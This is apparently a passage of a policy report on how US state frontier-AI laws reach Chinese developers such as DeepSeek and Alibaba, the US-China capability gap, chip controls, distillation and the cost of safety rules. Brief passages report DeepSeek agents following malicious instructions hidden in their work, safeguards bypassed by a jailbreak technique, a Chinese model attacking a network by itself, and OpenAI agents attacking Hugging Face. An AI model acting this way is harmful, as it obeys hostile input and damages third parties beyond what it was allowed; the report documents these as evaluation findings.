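Alibaba has plainly deployed its model in New York through the app. A paid API involves the same duties and gives the state better evidence, because Alibaba has the accountant's billing address and a contract with her. It also has income from New York that the state could try to seize.

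If an American cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to them, Alibaba may have no dealings with the accountant. Its duties probably still apply, because publishing the weights fits the law's definition of "deploy", which includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". But in court Alibaba could compare itself to the British machine maker, since an independent company brought the product to New York.

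The cloud company is much easier to sue, but the state has few grounds for doing so because the law's main duties fall on the developer. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes the RAISE Act before the March 2026 rewrite, says the act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

One penalty clause in the rewritten act is worded more broadly. It lets the state charge $1,000 a day if "any person" deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. An aggressive regulator could argue that this includes a cloud company that hosts such a model, which would then owe $365,000 a year. But that reading would also include an accountant who runs the model on her own computer. The rest of the section requires only large frontier developers to file a statement, and the act never defines a large frontier model, so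 a court would be more likely to treat the wording as careless drafting. Illinois has nearly the same clause.

The accountant has no duties under these laws when she runs the model herself. Alibaba became obliged to publish a transparency report when it released the weights, and it can still do that from Hangzhou. Its duty to report incidents has almost no practical effect, because it cannot see what her copy does. If the model deceived her or attacked another computer, Alibaba would find out only if someone told it.

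The FRONTIER Act would work in much the same way. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that had already sold API access to a model would have to publish a new report before releasing its weights. The Act would not impose a similar duty on companies that host the weights.

For today's DeepSeek and Qwen models, nobody in Buffalo or Hangzhou has a duty under these frontier laws in any of the four cases.

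### Bans on government devices

Governments moved faster to restrict their own use of Chinese AI than to regulate its developers. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, days after the chatbot became famous, and New York followed in February. Governor Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act ten months later, cited foreign surveillance and censorship. In December 2025 Congress passed a defense act that required the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI from its systems.

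A state needs no jurisdiction over DeepSeek to impose these bans, because they apply to the state's own staff. The bans keep officials from typing confidential information into a service that stores data in China, and they reduce the risk that government software will depend on a Chinese supplier. They don't restrict private companies or hackers in the state, or require DeepSeek to test anything. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

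### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a defense law. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The list has 188 entries, according to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026) counts 80 companies plus their subsidiaries, which may explain the difference.

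The Pentagon's two grounds were that Alibaba was affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and that it contributed to the defense industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denied any relationship with the commission and replied that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules: "A regulator is not an affiliate". The ministry does regulate the whole industry, so this is a strong reply if the Pentagon has no other evidence.

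Being on the list restricts a company's business with the Pentagon but is not a sanction in the usual sense. Since June 30, the Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed companies or subsidiaries they control. From 2027, the restrictions extend to buying their products through third parties, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. It is unclear how that will affect free models, because a contractor that builds software on downloaded Qwen weights has bought nothing from Alibaba but may still be selling the Pentagon an Alibaba product.

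The damage to Alibaba's reputation may matter more. Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist* reports that investors treat the label as a warning that tougher trade restrictions could follow. Alibaba had been arguing with the Pentagon since at least February, when the department posted a version of the list and withdrew it within minutes. Alibaba said it had sent evidence and answered questions, then learned of its listing from the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

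The lawsuit has had one success so far, against a separate law that barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also worked for anyone on the list. Lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and American defense contractors, and they dropped the Chinese ones, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. On October 26 a federal judge in San Jose blocked the restriction for Alibaba. The judge found that Alibaba was likely to win on this point and had lost chances to present its views to Congress, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

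Alibaba remains on the list because the court wants to see the Pentagon's evidence before it rules on the listing itself. The phone maker Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC got off the list after suing. The drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 but made some progress on appeal in August.

The list does not directly make Alibaba's models safer. Neither of the Pentagon's grounds for listing Alibaba concerns what Qwen can do, and the company would still be on the list even if it published the most thorough safety tests in the industry. The label may keep some risky software out of military systems, but it gives Alibaba no reason to make the software safer. American policy was also inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba by May 11, four weeks before the listing, although none had shipped by then.

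One federal action did examine how the models behave, an evaluation of several DeepSeek models published in September 2025 by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the weights, but it could not make DeepSeek fix the problem.

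### Do safety laws burden only American labs?

As of December 2026, American labs can correctly object that these laws impose costs on them but not on their Chinese competitors. OpenAI has to write a framework and follow it, and from 2028 it must pay for the audit Illinois requires. DeepSeek can offer a model to the same customers without doing any of this.

The cause is mostly the size of the models, though. An American company that had trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have no duties under these laws either. This is a good answer to complaints about unequal treatment. It is a weaker answer if Chinese developers' smaller models can match much larger American ones, but the obvious remedy then is a better threshold, which would also cover some American companies that are now exempt.

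For models above the threshold, states have some leverage through access to their markets. A company that wants American customers has a reason to publish a framework even if nobody could force it to pay a fine. Alibaba's fight over the Pentagon list suggests that it cares a lot about its standing in the United States. DeepSeek sells API access abroad, but people can use its models without paying it, so the threat of losing American customers is weaker.

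The federal government could threaten much stronger action than a state can. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, using its power over technology from "foreign adversaries", a list that also includes China. But a ban would remove the safe models along with the dangerous ones, and it would not erase copies of the weights that people already have.

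A duty on American hosts would be more precise. A law could require cloud companies to check, before offering a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that its developer had published a framework and a transparency report. If the developer had not, the host could either refuse to offer the model or use its copy of the weights to test the model and publish the results. States could probably impose this duty even under the current version of the FRONTIER Act, which lets them regulate companies that deploy AI.

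A host duty would close much of the gap on the third route. It would cost cloud companies money, and some would drop safe models. They would also need a reliable estimate of a foreign developer's compute, although for an open-weight model they at least know the number of parameters. The duty still wouldn't reach the accountant who runs the model on her own computer, or a criminal who did the same.

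## How far behind the American labs are the Chinese ones?

On broad tests in late 2026, the best Chinese models score about as well as the best public American models did six to eight months earlier. Estimates published during the year range from about two to nine months because researchers used different tests, counted different models and had different rules for a tie. A shortage of advanced chips holds the Chinese companies back. Training on the answers of American models probably helps them keep up, but there is little evidence of how much it helps.

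### Eight months or five?

"Months behind" means the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and it scores 150.0. Two Chinese models beat that score on April 20, 2026: a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max with 150.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 151.6. Chinese labs took 256 days, or nearly eight and a half months, to pass GPT-5.

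On April 20, though, the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, was about five months behind the American frontier. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. This is consistent with the figure of eight and a half months, which is how long China took to pass one particular score.

The estimated gap depends heavily on what counts as a tie. On April 19 the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. By a strict comparison, that put China more than eight months behind. But when Epoch AI compares the two countries, it treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule GLM-5.1 had already caught GPT-5, and the gap was five months. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so a difference of 0.06 is not meaningful, yet counting it lengthens the estimated gap by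 more than three months. Averaging over many days makes the estimate more stable.

### Open-weight models and internal models

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. Epoch separately found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026.

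Epoch used a more generous rule for the four-month open-weight figure than for the seven-month one, so the difference between them doesn't show that China nearly halved its deficit. For the open-weight figure, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the average rose to six months.

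"Open-weight" is also only a rough synonym for "Chinese". Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed, but OpenAI and Google also publish smaller open models. Epoch's earlier open-weight average, a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, partly compares American companies with each other, because Meta's Llama models were often the best open ones in that period. The synonym is becoming less accurate now that Alibaba keeps its flagship closed. If a closed Qwen model became China's best, an open-weight figure would overstate how far behind China was.

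All these figures cover only public models. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and sells it from March, and a Chinese company releases an equal in September. The public gap is six months, but the American lab had its model eight months before the Chinese release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the public gap at six to seven months and adds two because OpenAI and Anthropic hold models back, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's judgment, since nobody outside the companies has a list of finished models with dates.

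### Why DeepSeek's tests and the government's disagree

DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro in April 2026 put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the same model that month and concluded that it performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
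|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |

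V4-Pro nearly keeps up on the well-known public tests but falls far behind on the two with private questions. One likely reason is that developers train toward public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard industry practice, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are losing. Epoch has also noticed that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

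CAISI combines the results using a method from school exams. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro is rated 800 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

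Readers have some reason to be wary of CAISI. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. One American model also cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for comparable work.

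In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI's choice of tests matters more here than its motives, since there is some evidence against bias. It picked its V4-Pro tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, the opposite of its finding on cost seven months earlier.

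CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as similar to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, so that puts it six months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4-Pro on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI gave both models' results. The July assessment also left out the abstract puzzles, one of V4-Pro's weakest areas. So the fall from eight months to six may be due as much to the change in tests as to Zhipu's progress.

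### Hacking, percentages and the late-November scores

The gap is smaller for hacking than overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July, using short tests of specific skills and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. NDTV reports that the institute found them four to seven months behind in these tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

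A lag in months can also hide a skill that no Chinese model has yet. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of Moonshot's model. According to The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a complete exploit, one that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 could still attack a small, badly defended company network by itself once it had a way in.

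Some of the most optimistic numbers for China are differences in score, which don't measure how far behind it is in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites a lead of 2.7% for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. V4-Pro scored 97% in mathematics, only three points below GPT-5.5, in the same evaluation that put it eight months behind. When scores are close to the maximum, a small difference can represent a long time.

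The measured gap between the same two models can depend on the index. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one writer notes that Kimi K2.6 beat Opus 4.6 by 54 to 53 on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Kimi K2.6 came out two and a half months later, so the gap on that index was at most two and a half months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was still 3.7 points behind.

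Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so its recent scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. In August GLM-5.3 had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Chinese models did not get worse, but the gap grew from 3 points to 18 because Artificial Analysis added tests on which they do poorly, including one for made-up answers, and because the American labs released stronger models. The two effects can't be separated without scores for the August models on the new index.

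Tom's Hardware also reports that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. That same month, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's own figure of up to nine months is a projection from Mozilla's estimate, based on the assumption that new limits on chips and distillation will slow Chinese labs down.

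| Estimate | Date or period | Compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Public American and Chinese models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | 4 on average, 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
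| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Press projection | Up to 9 |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Public gap plus internal models | 8 to 9 |

All the recent estimates of the gap are below twelve months, so DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to pass the one-year test in *Frontier AI Auditing* and count as frontier developers by capability.

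### Chips

The American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues that chips and memory limit China, rather than power, data or people. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. Chinese and American labs pre-train on much the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

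The US government has loosened and tightened its controls on chips in the past year. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

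The license could have let Alibaba train a model above the American states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An H200 performs about three times as many operations per second as the A100 chip in Heim and Koessler's calculation. Running at 20 to 60% of top speed, 75,000 H200s would reach the threshold in about four to eleven weeks.

Chinese developers could still use restricted chips by renting them in data centers elsewhere in Asia, since the chips never entered China. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of helping China get restricted chips.

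According to Reuters and Bloomberg reports cited by Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centers in the region now have spare capacity. But the new rule can hardly explain the low Chinese scores of late November, because most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training must have happened before the rule existed. Any large effect would show up in 2027 models.

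Congress may go further in the annual defense bill. By December 1 lawmakers were circulating language from several chip bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and ban remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions, but the final text had not been settled.

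DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, which requires rewriting software built for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to run on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In late September DeepSeek announced it was working with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend and published part of the code, according to Inc. Russia.

The switch would protect DeepSeek from American export rules but leave it with slower hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 in dense workloads. DeepSeek would need 17 or 18 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip on paper, and more in practice, because connecting many chips wastes some of their speed. The Huawei chip also moves data to and from memory about a fifth as fast as Nvidia's.

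### Distillation

If computing power alone would put China 13 months behind, something else must explain why the gap is smaller. American labs mostly blame distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek were disguising their access to its models by going through other companies' services.

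The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly on coding by AI agents, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk reports that in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions.

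To support its February accusations, Anthropic cited internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic holds the logs. Even a perfect log would show only that a company collected answers, not how much they improved its model.

The 151 million exchanges are at least enough data to matter for later training, though not enough to replace pre-training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion, less than 1% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3, but later training needs far less data. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. That model scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. DeepSeek was copying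 its own model and could see all of its reasoning, so a company copying Claude from outside would probably gain less.

From evidence of this kind, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. The remaining months match the observed gap almost exactly, so the estimate attributes none of the catching up to anything else Chinese labs might do well. If DeepSeek's engineers also get more out of each chip than American engineers do, distillation must account for less. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, since labs with more chips can run more experiments. It thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because a company that waits can also buy last year's training data cheaply and learn which methods worked.

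Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek has given the most specific denial. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems. Its denial addresses the 2025 accusation about R1, but not the later ones.

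The American companies have also made copying harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use filters to detect bulk collection. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these figures hold up and distillation matters as much as the think tank estimates, the gap should widen in 2027.

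Copiers can get around the defenses, though. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a customer has to see which files an agent edits and which commands it runs. A Chinese lab can record those steps, run the finished code to see whether it works, and train on the successes without seeing the reasoning.

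## Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

The safety laws that American states have passed so far cost labs too little to hand China the lead. Writing a safety framework and hiring an auditor probably cost a leading lab 1 or 2% of what it spends on training, and the lab can keep training in the meantime. A one-year pause that bound only American labs could hand China the lead, because it would be longer than recent estimates of how far ahead those labs are. The effect of requiring government approval before release, or waiting periods during development, is harder to judge.

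People who object to rules on these grounds rarely spell out the whole argument. It has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow down the labs they cover.
2. Chinese labs would not slow down equally.
3. The slowdown would exceed the American lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks the rules reduce.

The argument that binding rules would hand China the lead works only if all of its premises are true. If a rule delays American labs by two weeks and they are six months ahead, they stay ahead, however terrible a Chinese lead would be. Some people make the weaker claim that any shortening of the lead is a loss. That may be true, but then the rule's benefits only have to outweigh a two-week delay, rather than the harm of China taking the lead.

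### From Sacramento to the White House

OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that federal policy should protect America's edge in AI.

President Trump was blunter in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*) and called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to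 China*.

These remarks are about how bad a Chinese lead would be, and include no estimate of how much delay a particular rule would cause. Trump himself signed the voluntary accord on controls and audits that same month.

### What each kind of rule costs

The only detailed estimate of compliance costs comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that favors safety rules. Two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. The post assumes that a big company would pay more for similar work, perhaps $25 million, and guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told the blogger that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%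 of training costs. The post adds another 1% for future demands such as outside audits.

On these figures, an American lab that could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large under the rules. The post equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of compute always add the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. The inputs are rough guesses, but even if the true cost were ten times as high, the lead would shrink by only one to two months.

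Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases that Anthropic must pay for within twelve months. The same cost would ruin a small lab, but that matters more for competition between American companies than for the race with China.

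Requiring approval before release could cause much longer delays. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. No American law yet gives an agency that power over frontier models. The best evidence on delay comes from China, where companies held back chatbots for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals.

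A three-month wait for approval does not necessarily slow a lab's development of new models, because the lab can train the next model while the last one waits. Its releases all come three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. The lab loses revenue and customer feedback. It falls further behind with each generation only if the rule also stops it from training the next model or using the finished one internally.

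Amodei has proposed a rule of that second kind. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

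Such a wait sets researchers back by less than its full length, because they can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new one would make them 20% faster. In 90 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 75 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 45 days. The rule therefore sets research back most when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when Amodei thinks people most need time to study the new model.

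| Kind of rule | Example | Rough loss of development time |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing duties | SB 53 in California | Days |
| Outside audits | SB 315 in Illinois, from 2028 | Days |
| Approval before release | Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Up to months for the first model, but need not accumulate |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Perhaps two to six weeks per model |
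| Pause in training | None required by American law | The whole length of the pause |

### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

Chinese developers probably would not slow down by choice. In January 2026 Amodei himself wrote that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on the question, refers to Zhipu and Moonshot "turning the crank". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chinese companies have recently adopted some limits, but these mostly concern which models they publish and what those models can do, and there is little sign that any of the companies is training more slowly.

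But Chinese labs could slow down without wanting to. If about half of their catching up comes from training on American models' answers, as the Institute for Progress estimates, then later American releases would give them less to copy. A lab that only copied would stay as far behind as before, while one that learned nothing from abroad would gain a month for every month the Americans lost. Real Chinese labs are somewhere in between, and how much they gain also depends on the rule. Holding back a finished American model deprives them of answers to copy, but training more slowly while keeping every existing model on sale does not.

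A slowdown also wouldn't give China the advanced chips it lacks. Qian doesn't expect enough researchers to move there during the slowdown to matter, since leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

If Chinese labs keep their full pace, which is the worst case for American labs, a one-off delay shortens the American lead by the length of the delay. A slower pace shortens it by the fraction of speed lost times the duration, so labs that work 10% more slowly for two years lose 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 months. The table uses leads of four and nine months, which are near the low and high ends of the estimates for 2026.

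| Slowdown, American labs only | Months lost | Left of a four-month lead | Left of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and audits, at 2% of training cost | 0.1 to 0.2 | About 3.8 | About 8.8 |
| One-off delay of one month | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 10% slower for two years | 2.4 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| One-year pause | 12 | 8 months behind | 3 months behind |

Whether their lead is estimated at four months or nine, American labs would still be ahead after a one-month delay. They would also be ahead after two years at a 10% slower pace, although that would use up more than half of a four-month lead. If the slower pace continued, a four-month lead would last 40 months and a nine-month lead seven and a half years. Both periods would double if Chinese labs lost half as much time as American ones because they had less to copy.

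Whether a rule delays every new model matters more than whether each delay lasts four weeks or six. If a rule delayed training by a month for each new model, a lab that trains three models a year would lose three months a year, and a four-month lead would be gone in 16 months. Lawmakers who want to protect the lead should therefore ask whether a lab can meet a duty while it trains the next model.

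### Some rules could lengthen the lead

Security measures can help preserve an American lead, although the arithmetic so far counts every safety measure as lost time. A thief who copies an American model's weights gains all its capability at once. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five levels of protection on a scale from the research organization RAND. The companies could probably not stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a government's hackers.

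Suppose a lab has a nine-month lead that a theft would wipe out, and better security would delay the lab by one month but lower the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. On average, the security would preserve 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 months of lead, which is more than the one-month delay. With a four-month lead, it would preserve only 0.8 months, slightly less than the delay. Anthropic made a choice of this kind in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the new weights better.

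Amodei also thinks that safety can help a company compete. He describes a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practices attract staff and customers until rivals copy them. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies often then become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's success, and it concerns competition among American labs. It counters the claim that caution always loses a company business, but the evidence that caution helps against China is much weaker than the evidence on security.

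### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed what a more capable swarm might do. Training would continue under his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

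He thinks the democracies can slow down alone only to a point. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that if American companies delayed their work by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead while slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he backs: limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protection against theft, and measures against distillation.

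In a second essay on November 30, Anthropic's CEO estimated that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months and called the company's six-week delay "very substantial". He still rejects a full pause, writing that "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

His numbers are not quite consistent. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and the lead is six to 12 months, they would gain a year at best and have no lead left at the end. To get two years, they would need a much longer lead or an agreement with China, which he expects to be the hardest step.

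### How far ahead is far enough?

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter chip controls, so that America would feel safe enough to slow down, how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better", and Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". If no lead is ever large enough, the condition for slowing down is never met, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

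She thinks the cause is more psychological than technical. Chinese models were months behind on broad tests throughout the past year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or might win. When the test results favor America, people worry instead about China's engineers, power stations, factories or the popularity of its open models. Some of these advantages are real, but most have little effect on who builds the most capable model, so they don't show that America would lose its lead in model capability by slowing down for a few months.

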